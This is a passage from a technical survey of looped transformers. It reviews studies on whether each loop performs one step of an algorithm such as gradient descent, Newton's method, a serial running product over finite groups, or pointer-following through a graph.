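The state stores values that result from the weight, not the weight itself, so a probe would have to reconstruct the weight from them. The next loop computes its step from these same values, so both the match claim and the use claim hold.

All this shows only that suitable weights exist. Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that they are the best ones. They let training choose A and a vector u, which would mix the inputs into the numbers r. Their theorem covers L loops and makes these assumptions:

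- The inputs come from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the weights w from one with covariance Σ⁻¹.
- The outputs contain no noise.
- Training minimizes the expected squared error after the last loop, over all possible prompts.
- The number of examples n is large enough that 8Ld²/√n ≤ 4⁻ᴸ.

The minimum then has u = 0, so the best model performs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The best A is close to Σ⁻¹, and gets closer as the number of examples grows. The loss at the minimum is at most

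8Ld² · 4ᴸ/√n

The proof starts from a formula for the loss when u = 0:

loss = E[tr((I − A^{1/2}SA^{1/2})^{2L})]

Here I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, the expression inside is (1 − AS)²ᴸ, the square of the residual after L steps. If S were the same in every prompt, A = S⁻¹ would solve the problem in one step. But S varies with the examples drawn, so a fixed A can only approximate S⁻¹, and the later loops reduce the error left by the first.

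A second theorem shows that if Σ is the identity and u stays at zero during training, gradient flow (gradient descent on the network's weights with infinitely small steps) brings A close to its best value. In experiments with d = 10, A converged to nearly the identity, as predicted. Related runs with d = 5 gave the same result, even with fewer examples than dimensions. Models trained with 2 or 5 loops kept improving when run for many more, both on ordinary test prompts and on inputs with a different covariance. This is expected if each loop is a gradient step, because further steps bring the regression weights closer to the solution.

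This is the clearest case so far of a model learning one algorithm step per loop without targets for its intermediate states. But the model had few alternatives, because Gatmiry and colleagues fixed every weight except A and u in advance, and when u is zero the loop performs a gradient step for any symmetric A. Training mainly had to find a good preconditioner, rather than discover gradient descent among the many computations a full transformer block could perform.

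### A bound that one step can beat

With d = 10 and two loops, the theorem requires the number of examples, n, to be at least 655 million. The bound then guarantees a loss of at most 1, compared with 10 for a model that always answers zero. One gradient step has a loss on the order of d²/n, or about 0.00000015 if we ignore constant factors. Each additional loop multiplies the required number of examples by more than 16.

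Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) argue in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that the result on training can only guarantee a final loss on the order of d^{5/2}L4ᴸ/√n, which is worse than the d²/n of a single step for every choice of n, d and L. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer a looped model over one pass through the same layer, although more loops did lead to a lower loss in the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues.

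Huang and colleagues repaired the result by estimating more precisely how far S strays from its average. Their version needs only slightly more examples than dimensions (more by a factor of a power of log d). With Σ equal to the identity, training can bring the loss down to roughly

(L²d log²d / n)ᴸ

The expression in brackets is below 1 when n is large enough, so each extra loop now lowers the guaranteed loss instead of raising it. With on the order of log d loops, the loss can fall below any chosen power of 1/d.

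Each step of gradient descent shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor, so reaching an error of 1/d² or 1/d³ takes a number of steps proportional to log d. Huang and colleagues note that with a constant step size, gradient descent also needs this many steps to recover the weights accurately. This nearly proves the growth claim for linear looped models, though the growth is with the dimension of the problem rather than the length of the input.

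Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, had already avoided the need for so many examples in another way. They set the weights of a linear looped transformer by hand and proved that its error after T loops is at most proportional to exp(−T/2κ). A number of examples proportional to d is enough to keep κ low. Their task is a variant of regression in which the model outputs a vector instead of a single number. Their proof does not address whether training would find these weights.

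### Untied transformers look more like Newton

Fu and colleagues asked which algorithm an ordinary transformer, with different weights in every layer, resembles on the same task. They trained a 12-layer, 8-head model on problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they then fitted a new output layer to get the prediction the model could make at that depth.

They compared these predictions with those of gradient descent and Newton's iteration on the same prompts, using two measures. The first was the cosine similarity between the model's errors and the algorithm's. For the second, they gave the model many new inputs after the same examples, found the weights that best fitted its answers, and compared them with the algorithm's weights. For each layer, they recorded the number of algorithm steps that gave the best match.

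Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. One layer seems unlikely to perform hundreds of gradient steps, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the model does something closer to Newton's method.

They then made the problem much harder for gradient descent. Half of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance were 100 and half were 1, and the eigenvectors changed at random from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on the easier data. Because the eigenvectors change, no fixed preconditioner, such as the A in Gatmiry and colleagues' model, works for all prompts.

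The two results are compatible. The linear looped model could do little except gradient descent, while the ordinary transformer had softmax attention, feed-forward layers and separate weights for each layer. The looped model of Yang and colleagues shares its weights like the linear model but has full layers like the ordinary transformer, so neither result shows which algorithm it runs.

### Why a falling error is not enough

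Any method that converges to the right answer has a falling error curve, but the curve's shape is slightly better evidence of which method a model uses. Gradient descent removes a constant fraction of the error at each step, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas the curve for Newton's method bends downwards. This comparison assumes that each loop performs one step. A model whose successive loops performed one, two and then four gradient steps would have exactly the same curve as Newton's method and pass through the same weights, as in the small example.

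The number of steps also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that raise the residual to the nth power in one step. Newton's iteration is the case n = 2, so three Newton steps raise the residual to the eighth power, as does one step of the method with n = 8. A layer that reduces the residual as much as three Newton iterations could therefore be performing one step of a different algorithm.

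Even the formula for an update may not settle whether it is a gradient method or Newton's iteration. Earlier papers had described one update learned by linear transformers as preconditioning followed by a gradient step. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) shows that the preconditioning continues in every layer, and that a simplified version of the update is exactly Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix.

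Fu and colleagues' model matched BFGS, another method that uses curvature information, about as regularly as it matched Newton's method, so they claim only that it approximates some method of this kind. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly.

Their experiments still show how to narrow the choice of algorithm. Comparing predictions on the same prompts is more informative than comparing average errors, and data with a high condition number separates algorithms that behave similarly on easy data. Altering the model's state would add evidence about whether the model uses it. In the linear model of Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, one can calculate exactly how the following steps should change if the numbers r_i after loop 3 are replaced with those from another set of weights. Doing the same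 in a full transformer block would first require finding where it keeps the equivalent numbers.

### Nonlinear blocks

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) extends the step-per-loop results beyond purely linear blocks by adding layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size. The power method finds the direction in which a set of data varies most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result. The trained layer learns this update, and when it is looped, its error falls exponentially with the number of loops. The error curve gets closer to that of the power method as training gets longer.

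*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses softmax attention, as in ordinary transformers. In logistic regression, each output is one of two labels instead of a number. The paper trains a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, then loops it. The trained layer performs normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length, so a network can learn a different step-by-step method from the one used to produce its training targets.

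In both papers, the block is trained on a single pass and looped only afterwards. Each loop is therefore likely to be one step, because single-pass training can't teach the block to spread a step over several loops or to do something different in later ones. This training is closer to that of Shapiro's supervised model than to that of Yang and colleagues' model, whose block learned while running for 20 loops. Neither result shows that a nonlinear block trained only on its final answers would learn the same steps.

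### Fixed points instead of steps

A looped model can also refine an answer without following the steps of a known algorithm. A fixed point is a state that the block leaves unchanged, h* = F(h*, e), where e is the injected input. If each loop brings the state closer to such a point, the answer improves and then stops changing. This fits what Yang and colleagues observed and explains why their model needed input injection. Without injection, the influence of the prompt fades over successive loops, and their model's error rose soon after the trained number of loops.

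On this view, the number of loops depends on the accuracy required. If each loop multiplies the error by 0.2, getting below 1% takes three loops and getting below one in a million takes nine. The intermediate states also differ from those of a discrete algorithm. After three rounds of refinement, the state holds a rough version of the answer, whereas after three hops of an eight-hop walk, it should hold a node that may be unrelated to the final one. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration have the same fixed point, so the solution a model converges to doesn't show which method it used.

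*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) turns this idea into a halting rule. Its looped transformer runs until the hidden state stops changing, and it damps the updates so that the state does not oscillate around the solution. Harder inputs take longer to settle, so they receive more loops without the time penalty of ACT or the prior of PonderNet. This supports the claim that loop count grows with difficulty, but the count is a convergence time, which need not equal any algorithm's number of steps.

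It is less clear whether a stable loop also solves harder problems than those in training, and *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats this as an open question. The linear regression models of Gatmiry and colleagues improved with extra loops, but extra loops don't help on every task. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a block that learned to identify which nodes of a graph are connected, using three loops on paths of four nodes. On paths of 16 nodes, it was exactly right with six loops. With fewer, it had not yet linked the whole path, and with more, it began to add connections that did not exist.

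## Running products in finite groups

A running product has one exact value at every position, so it is easier to tell which algorithm a model runs than in regression, where the estimates are rough. Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 looped transformers, most of them on running products, and measured how many loops each position needed.

The inputs are members of a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two operations combine into another one from the set, every operation has one that undoes it, and combining them is associative. The permutations of a row of cards, meaning all the ways to rearrange them, form a group. Here are four shuffles of three cards that start in the order A B C:

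| Position | Shuffle | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | B A C |
| 2 | Move the last card to the front | C B A |
| 3 | Swap the first two | B C A |
| 4 | Swap the last two | B A C |

The order of the shuffles matters. Doing the second one first would leave the cards as A C B after two shuffles, not C B A.

Given the shuffles g₁ to g_n, the model must output the running product p_i = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ g_i at every position i. This is the single shuffle with the same effect as the first i shuffles together. A parallel scan can combine shuffles 3 and 4 before computing where the first two leave the cards.

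Zhang and colleagues used four main groups:

| Group | Members | Size | Depth that is enough in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | The numbers 0 to 59, added with wrap-around at 60 | 60 | Fixed |
| S4 | All permutations of four objects | 24 | Fixed |
| A5 | The permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps | 60 | Grows with log n |
| S5 | All permutations of five objects | 120 | Grows with log n |

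The last column follows from the results of Liu and colleagues, who proved that a transformer of fixed depth can handle inputs of any length in groups like Z60 and S4. For A5 and S5, no fixed depth is enough for a transformer of reasonable width, unless two complexity classes that most complexity theorists consider different are equal. A scan works for all four groups. Parity is also a running product, in a group with two members, "keep" and "switch".

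The looped models had blocks of two or four layers and at most 25 million parameters. Training inputs started very short and grew to 32 elements. The loss was computed on the product at every position, but only after the last loop, so the earlier loops had no targets. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the loop budget as a function of the input length n, such as n, n/2 or ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3.

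### When each position settles

Their main measure is convergence time, the first loop after which the answer at a position no longer changes. With ŷ_i^t as the answer that the output layer gives for position i after loop t, and T as the last loop, it is

τ(n, i) = min{k : ŷ_i^t = ŷ_i^T for all t ≥ k}

The largest value over all positions, τ_max(n), is the number of loops the whole input needs. Zhang and colleagues calculate it only for inputs that the model solves, so that the model's failure rate doesn't affect a measure of how it works.

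A constant τ_max(n) suggests a shortcut or a gradual refinement of all positions together, logarithmic growth suggests a parallel scan, and linear growth suggests serial computation.

To calibrate the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained parity models that received one more bit of the input at each loop. Such a model can't finish position i before loop i, so τ_max should rise by one loop per bit, and the measured slope was 1.00. The calibration is weaker for low slopes. Parity models with a fixed budget of 12 loops had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the few lengths they solved, although the cap prevents τ_max from growing indefinitely. A low slope over a few short lengths therefore does not identify a shortcut.

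Convergence time also measures only when the output layer can decode the answer. The model may have finished computing it earlier, in a different form.

### Why late loops say little

Zhang and colleagues show that, once the state has settled, we cannot tell whether each loop does separate work by skipping one and seeing whether the answer changes, or by comparing what successive loops do.

Suppose a model has 32 loops and its state stops changing after loop 10. This state is a fixed point, so skipping loop 20 makes no difference, and loops 20 and 21 look identical because they apply the same operation to the same state. Both would be true whether the first ten loops carried out ten steps of an algorithm or did something with no separate steps.

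Zhang and colleagues trained 64 models on parity and on adding one to a binary number. All of them were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Even among models that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy ranged from 10 to 95%. Fifty of the models solved enough longer inputs to test the effect of skipping a loop, and skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong. Measures of similarity between successive loops were at most weakly related to accuracy on longer inputs, with rank correlations between -0.32 and 0.32.

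The proof assumes the state has stopped changing. A second version covers states that still move slightly, provided each loop brings nearby states closer together. In the 64 models, each loop in the final third of the budget changed the state by less than 1%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't establish that the loops bring nearby states closer together. They offer the proof as an explanation of the results. The proof doesn't apply to models that never settle, including some of those trained on Z60.

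Measures taken while the model was still working were more useful than late ones. In three sets of 16 models, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a 32-element input each model solved within its loop budget. The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on longer inputs was 0.90 for A5, 0.83 for S4 and 0.58 for parity. One late measure was also useful for A5. The similarity of successive states had a correlation of −0.77, because it separated the models that were still computing from those that had failed to learn the task.

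### A fixed number of positions per loop

On S4 and A5, every model that learned the task solved the positions from left to right at a nearly constant rate. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved part the frontier. It moves at about v positions per loop, so position i settles at about loop i/v, and an input of length n takes about n/v loops.

The speed depends on the loop budget in training. A model that has n/2 loops for n elements has to solve at least two positions per loop to finish in time. The trained models ran at almost exactly the minimum speed:

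v ≈ training length / training loops

These are the results for S4, with blocks of two layers:

| Loops in training | Speed required | Median speed v | Range over runs | Share of a 64-element input solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.52 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.93–2.13 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.60–4.00 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. Across 23 models and an eightfold range of required speeds, v was proportional to the required speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where a power of 1 would be exact proportionality. The last column shows results for inputs twice as long as any in training, with 2.5 times the usual number of loops. The two fastest kinds of model did badly on this test, so a high speed at the training lengths doesn't mean a model has learned a better general method.

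In these models, the number of loops increases in proportion to the number of steps in a serial algorithm. But a 32-element input takes 64, 32, 16 or 8 loops depending on how the model was trained, while the left-to-right method always takes 31 multiplications. We therefore can't infer how many steps the task has from the loop count.

Only the models with v = 1 also match the left-to-right method loop by loop. After loop t, their newest solved position holds p_t, the same product that left-to-right multiplication gives after t elements. A model with v = 4 completes four products in each loop, although its block has only two layers. One way to do this would be to multiply neighbouring elements together in advance and then combine the results with the running product. The speed alone doesn't show whether the models do that.

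The loss plausibly explains why the models don't run faster than necessary. It counts only the answers after the last loop, so finishing early brings no benefit. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training prefers the slowest adequate solution. That would require finding faster solutions that are equally easy to train and showing that training avoids them. The team hasn't searched for such solutions.

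### Where the budget law stops

On other tasks, the law holds only between a lower and an upper limit. Parity models never ran slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had. Zhang and colleagues explain that attention can combine several bits without added complexity, so a slower model would be no simpler. The surplus loops at the end do nothing, which is why so many parity models gave uninformative results in the skipping test.

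The models' speed on A5 has an upper limit. When training required speeds of 0.5, 1 and 2, they reached 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but when it required 4, they reached only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to the size of A5's multiplication table, which has 60 × 60 entries, compared with 24 × 24 for S4.

The limit may apply only to models of this size and design. *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) tested looped transformers four times as wide as the small models of Zhang and colleagues on products of 128 elements. The score was accuracy on the last product when the earlier ones were already correct. With 16 loops on A5, a standard design scored 54%, and a version that rotates the state between loops scored 81%. Finishing 128 positions in 16 loops takes an average of eight positions per loop. The experiment didn't measure convergence time, so these models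 could be running a fast serial method or something closer to a scan.

The law also fails under mixed budgets, where the required speed varies with input length. With ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 loops, a 4-element input gets 5 loops and requires a speed of 0.8, while a 32-element input gets 8 loops and requires a speed of 4. The small S4 models ran at a speed of about 2, which is too slow for the longest inputs. The same models can reach a speed of 4 when every input length requires it, so the lower speed doesn't reflect a limit on what they can compute. Larger models were a little faster, with a median of 2.73. On Z60, speeds under this budget varied widely, from 1.82 to 5.17.

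### More loops for the same input

If a model solves v positions per loop, it should get the first positions right and the last ones wrong when it runs too few loops. Running more loops should then correct the last positions without any change to the input or the weights.

On 32-element inputs, the S4 models with the mixed budget got 69% of positions right after the 8 loops of their training schedule and 97% after 16. Researchers usually give a looped model extra loops so that it can handle longer inputs, but here the inputs were no longer than those in training.

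Models for S5 with n loops in training provide an even closer check. Their speed is 1, so after t loops they should have the first t positions right and be guessing among 120 permutations for the rest. For 32-element inputs, this predicts the following accuracies:

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 13% | 26% | 38% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Measured accuracy | 13% | 26% | 38% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

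The agreement is worse beyond the training lengths. On 64-element inputs, accuracy after 48 loops was 64% instead of the predicted 75%.

Extra loops can also reduce accuracy. Between 16 and 48 loops, accuracy fell from 97% to 78% for the S4 models with the mixed budget and from 74% to 5% for the Z60 models. The S5 models kept improving until the frontier reached the end of the input, so models with a generous budget in training seem to tolerate extra loops better.

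This suggests a simple stopping rule, which is to measure v on inputs of the training lengths and then run each new input for ⌈n/v⌉ loops. With 48 elements and v = 2, that is 24 loops. The formula ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 would give only 9, enough for about 18 positions. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, the rule was nearly as accurate as choosing the best number of loops by checking against the correct answers. Unlike the halting units of ACT and PonderNet, it needs no extra training, but it works only if v stays the same on longer inputs.

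### Replacing part of the state

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the frontier reflects the computation itself or just a pattern in when answers become readable. They patched the state at one position after one loop and recorded which positions then gave wrong answers.

When an earlier position changed, positions that the frontier had already passed kept their correct products, while those it had not yet reached became incorrect. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed v measured from convergence times. This supports the use claim, because the later products evidently depend on the states at earlier positions.

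The replacements never affected positions to their left, but this is probably weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the models had no positional encodings, so their outputs could depend on input order only if each position could not attend to later ones. With that restriction, a replacement can't affect positions to its left, whatever algorithm the model runs.

When a product behind the frontier was damaged, it stayed wrong in at least 95% of cases in most of the models tested, but a model trained on A5 with n loops repaired nearly all of the damage within one loop. After loop 16, Zhang and colleagues also copied the whole solved part of the state from a run on one input into a run on another. An S4 model kept at least 97% of the copied products, while the A5 model restored the correct products for its own input at 99% of positions.

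On A5, the model used its stored products but could also restore them after a patch. Activation patching can therefore be misleading, because one would normally take an unchanged final answer to mean that the model doesn't use the patched state.

Zhang and colleagues then patched individual parts of the block. The first layer's attention accounted for nearly all of the influence between positions, and the second layer's for almost none. Patching can therefore identify which part of the block moves the frontier, but not which weights belong to a particular step, because every loop uses the same weights. When they altered the weights that seemed most important for a certain range of loops, the effects were just as large outside that range.

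### Serial work where a scan would be faster

The mixed budget gives 8 loops for 32 elements, and a parallel scan needs only 5 rounds, so a model that ran a scan could have solved every position within the budget. The trained models instead worked serially and got many of the later positions wrong.

One possible reason is that a scan has to find the element exactly 1, 2, 4 or 8 places to the left, which is hard without positional encodings. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with learned encodings, but their frontier still moved at a constant speed.

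Ordinary, unlooped transformers seem to compute running products with a scan rather than step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained unlooped language models on sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5 and used linear probes to test which running products were readable after each layer. A left-to-right method would add the same number of readable positions at each layer, while a scan would roughly double the number. The results resembled the doubling, and activation patching also pointed to a scan. Some of the models first computed whether the product was an even or odd permutation, then used a scan for the rest. None of the models showed signs of step-by-step simulation.

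Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights between layers makes transformers learn a serial algorithm instead of a scan. They cite Liu and colleagues for the scans in ordinary transformers, but Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim to know which method their networks learned. The probing and patching experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas are better evidence for scans. Even so, the looped and unlooped models come from different studies. Many of the unlooped models had been pretrained on ordinary text, and they also differed from the looped models in size and training data.

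Ordinary transformers don't always learn a scan either. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a four-layer transformer on S4 for five million updates, and it computed products reliably only for the first 9 positions. Beyond position 16, it almost always identified correctly whether the product was even or odd, but it gave the exact permutation in only 8.3% of those cases, the rate expected from guessing among the 12 permutations with the same parity. Parity depends only on how many odd permutations are in the sequence so far, not on their order, so the model had learned a shortcut to part of the answer.

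### How much sharing the weights matters

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of sharing more directly by varying it within one experiment. They trained networks with an effective depth of 12 layers that used between 1 and 12 different sets of weights, ranging from a single layer run 12 times to an ordinary transformer.

Separate weights add parameters, so they ran the experiment in two ways. In one, all networks had vectors of the same width, and those with more sets of weights had up to ten times as many parameters. In the other, they made the vectors narrower to keep the number of parameters equal. These are the accuracies per position on 64-element inputs, in percent:

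| Sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, equal width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| S4, equal parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A5, equal width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| A5, equal parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At equal width, separate weights did no harm, and every network with more than one set beat the fully looped one. At equal numbers of parameters, the ordinary transformer was worst on S4, and on A5 no network with three or more sets learned the task. (A network that gets the first two positions right and guesses the rest would score about 5%.)

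Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that reusing weights helps a model learn as well as saving parameters. But the networks with equal parameter counts also had narrower vectors, by a factor of about three with 12 sets of weights, and that alone could make a 60 × 60 multiplication table hard to learn. Two sets of weights also did better than one in all four rows, so complete sharing was not the best choice. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether or when the networks switch from serial work to a scan.

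### Learning the multiplication table first

With the usual training, none of the models learned to compute running products in S5. Complexity theory doesn't explain this, because the same task in A5 is in the same complexity class, and some models learned it fully, including on inputs twice as long as those in training. The models had trouble with S5 even on inputs of two elements.

The multiplication table of S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, four times as many as A5's. Zhang and colleagues measured how many training steps a model took to multiply pairs of elements with 98% accuracy. The smallest models took about 500 steps for S4, 2,500 for Z60 and 4,000 for A5, but hadn't learned S5 after 40,000. Models twice as wide learned S5 in 6,500 steps.

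They then trained the wider models on pairs alone for 20,000 steps before introducing longer inputs. All ten runs learned S5 and solved at least 92% of inputs twice as long as those in training. This figure is hard to reconcile with the slower progress on 64-element inputs reported above, but the models had clearly learned to chain the multiplications. The original failure therefore came from the training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can compute.

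The accuracy of S5 models on longer inputs seems to depend heavily on their training. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested a looped transformer on S5 with one loop per element. The model solved 68.2% of sequences of length 40, within the training range, but none of length 100 or more. With one loop for every eight elements, it solved at most 14.4% even at length 40.

Success on A5 also depended on the random starting point. Of 22 runs, 8 learned to chain the products, while the rest never got past the second position. The failed models had the same architecture and loop budget as the successful ones, so a suitable number of loops doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the algorithm.

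### Forcing serial input

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training succeeds more often when the model is forced to work serially. They revealed one element per loop, as in their calibration experiment. The models learned parity and handled inputs four times as long as those in training, but they failed on the larger groups, and adding targets for every loop did not help.

The failure on S5 is unsurprising, because models that saw the whole input at once also couldn't learn it without separate practice on pairs. The failure on A5 is harder to interpret. Training fails in 14 of 22 runs even without the restriction, so four failures in a row would happen about one time in six even if the restriction had no effect. Still, the result shows that a serial input schedule does not reliably produce a serial algorithm. Shapiro's model did learn to take one step per loop when trained with targets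 for every loop, but it started from a pretrained language model and could see all the rules from the beginning.

### Changing the speed of a trained model

Starting from a model that already worked was much more reliable. Zhang and colleagues took trained models, changed the loop budget and continued training. All four runs succeeded in each of these cases:

| Group | Loops before | Loops after | Speed before | Speed after |
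|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | n | ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S4 | n | ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S4 | ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 | n | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The models sped up or slowed down towards the speed the new budget required. The hard part of training on A5 is evidently finding any way to chain the products, and a model that has found one can learn to run it faster or slower.

The faster A5 models were less stable, however. On 32-element inputs, they were correct at 76% of positions after 12 to 16 loops but only 13% after 48.

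### Longer bit strings and convolutional networks

Zhang and colleagues also tested their findings on a public benchmark introduced in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021). The task is to output the running parity of a string of bits. The training strings have 32 bits, and Zhang and colleagues tested on strings of up to 512 bits.

With n loops for a string of n bits, two of four looped transformers solved nearly all 128-bit strings, and the other two failed at 64 bits. None of the four solved any 256-bit strings. The two successful models solved a constant 1.5 or so bits per loop. Models with ⌈log2 n⌉ + 3 loops failed on all strings longer than those in training. For 512 bits, they would have only 12 loops and would have to solve about 43 bits in each.

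Convolutional networks did much better. These networks compute each position's new vector from its immediate neighbours instead of using attention. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated a block of four convolutional layers, a design called a Deep Thinking network. They trained one such network with 10 loops on 32-bit strings, and it solved a 40-bit string in 11 loops, settling the early bits first. They compare this to a simple algorithm that goes through the string from start to finish.

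Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, improved the design by adding input injection and by training the block to make progress from the state it had reached after a random number of loops. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 loops solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 loops, and their answers stayed correct when they ran for longer. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) report in *DART* that very small networks of this kind can still overthink.

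With input injection but without the second change, the networks reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many loops, solving roughly 1.3 bits per loop instead of 2.6. The budget law may explain the difference. A network that always has 30 loops for 32 bits needs to solve only about one bit per loop, but it has to solve more per loop if its answer may be scored after fewer loops.

Bansal and colleagues also flipped single input bits after the network had solved a 48-bit string. The time the network took to correct its answer decreased linearly the later the flipped bit was in the string. Flipping a bit affects all later outputs, so this is consistent with a correction that travels along the string at a constant speed.

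In these networks, though, linear growth is weak evidence of a serial algorithm. Each convolutional layer reads one neighbour on either side, so information can travel only about four or five positions per loop, and any method that solves the task must take loops in proportion to the string's length. A transformer can read the whole string in a single loop, so its constant speed is more informative.

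Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same restriction explains why the convolutional networks work better on long strings. A layer that reads only its neighbours gets no interference from distant positions, while attention has to pick out the right position from more candidates as the string grows. The two kinds of network also differ in width and training method, so this remains a conjecture. Training a looped transformer whose attention covers only nearby positions would be one way to test it.

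## Following a permutation for a given number of hops

In the running-product tasks, the model was trained to output every intermediate product. Following pointers through a graph is a stricter test of the claim that loop counts match step counts, because the model outputs only the last node and can keep the intermediate nodes hidden in its state. Sesodia and colleagues trained small looped and untied transformers on this task and checked after which layer each intermediate node becomes readable. They also copied states between prompts to test whether the models use them.

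### Sixteen nodes in a ring

Allen-Zhu (2025) introduced the task in *Physics of Language Models* to measure how many steps a language model can take without writing any of them down. In the version that Sesodia and colleagues use, 16 nodes form a single ring in random order. Each node points to the next, so 16 hops lead back to the start. The prompt lists the 16 edges in shuffled order, followed by a start node and a number of hops.

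In one of their examples, the start node is 3 and the model must take four hops. The edges it needs are

3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2, 2 → 9

but the prompt scatters them among twelve others. The model has to find the edge that starts at 3, read 11 from it, find the edge that starts at 11, and so on. The correct answer is 9, and the intermediate nodes are 11, 6 and 2. The looped models have no input injection, so the edge list also has to survive in the states at its own positions while the walk goes on.

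Training used only the output after the last layer and never provided an intermediate node as a target, but it did include walks of every length. All walks had one hop for the first 7,000 of 100,000 training steps, and the maximum then grew to 15 hops by step 30,000. This curriculum makes a hop-by-hop method easier to discover, because the model can learn to take one hop before it has to take several.

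However, a model that learns short walks first doesn't necessarily compute long walks hop by hop. Allen-Zhu found that ordinary untied transformers also learn one-hop walks first, then two-hop walks, and so on. But Allen-Zhu reports that freezing a model that has learned one length and training new layers on top to add a hop fails completely. The lower layers also have to change, to keep information that the shorter walks didn't need.

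If a model can follow edges in reverse, it needs at most eight sequential steps to answer any query on a 16-node ring, because it can replace a long forward walk with a shorter backward one. Sesodia and colleagues therefore mainly examined walks of up to eight hops, for which the forward route is never longer than the backward one.

They also checked which direction the model followed on 12-hop walks, using one training run of a model with 16 loops. Probes could read all twelve nodes of the forward route, with peak scores of 0.92 to 0.96 after subtracting the shuffled-label control. The three nodes on the backward route peaked at only 0.29. The second node was most readable after loop 4 and the twelfth after loop 16, so this model followed the longer forward route at a little under one hop per loop. The shorter backward route would be more useful on long walks to a model with only 4 or 8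 loops, but the check didn't cover such models.

### Eight hops with 16, 8 and 4 loops

To find out how the loop budget affects the walk, Sesodia and colleagues compared three models with the same effective depth of 32 layers. They trained each model five times and show the runs that got at least 95% of eight-hop walks right. A node counts as readable from the first layer at which its probe score reaches 0.5. All the probes read the state at the last token before the answer.

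| Layers per loop | Loops | Runs shown | Progress on eight-hop walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | In two runs, about one hop per loop, with the answer readable by loop 12. In the third, the answer by loop 10, but hops 2 to 7 never readable |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | Roughly one hop per loop, but about two loops for the first hop and later two hops in a single loop |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | Several hops per loop, with the answer readable in the fourth loop |

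The model with eight loops comes closest to doing step n in loop n. The match is only approximate because the walk starts late and catches up, so decoding the state after an early loop n could give the node for step n − 1 instead of step n.

The two regular runs with 16 loops stopped at the answer, and no further hops became readable in the four or more remaining loops. Shapiro's retrofitted language model, by contrast, kept following its chain of rules when given extra loops. To stop in the right place, a model must track how many hops remain as well as which node it has reached, so the algorithm's state at each step is a pair of values, and the probes tested for only one of them.

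Sesodia and colleagues conclude that a looped model follows about one hop per loop when its budget allows and several hops per loop when it doesn't. This resembles the budget law on group products, but Zhang and colleagues changed the number of loops while keeping the same two-layer block, whereas Sesodia and colleagues used a larger block when there were fewer loops, so that every model runs through 32 layers in total.

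The three models look much more alike when we count layers instead of loops. The two regular runs with 16 loops finished eight hops within 24 layers, and the other models finished within 32, or about three to four layers per hop. We would see similar results if a hop took a few layers regardless of where the loop boundaries fell. Training a four-layer block with 4, 8 and 16 loops would separate the effect of the loop budget from that of the block.

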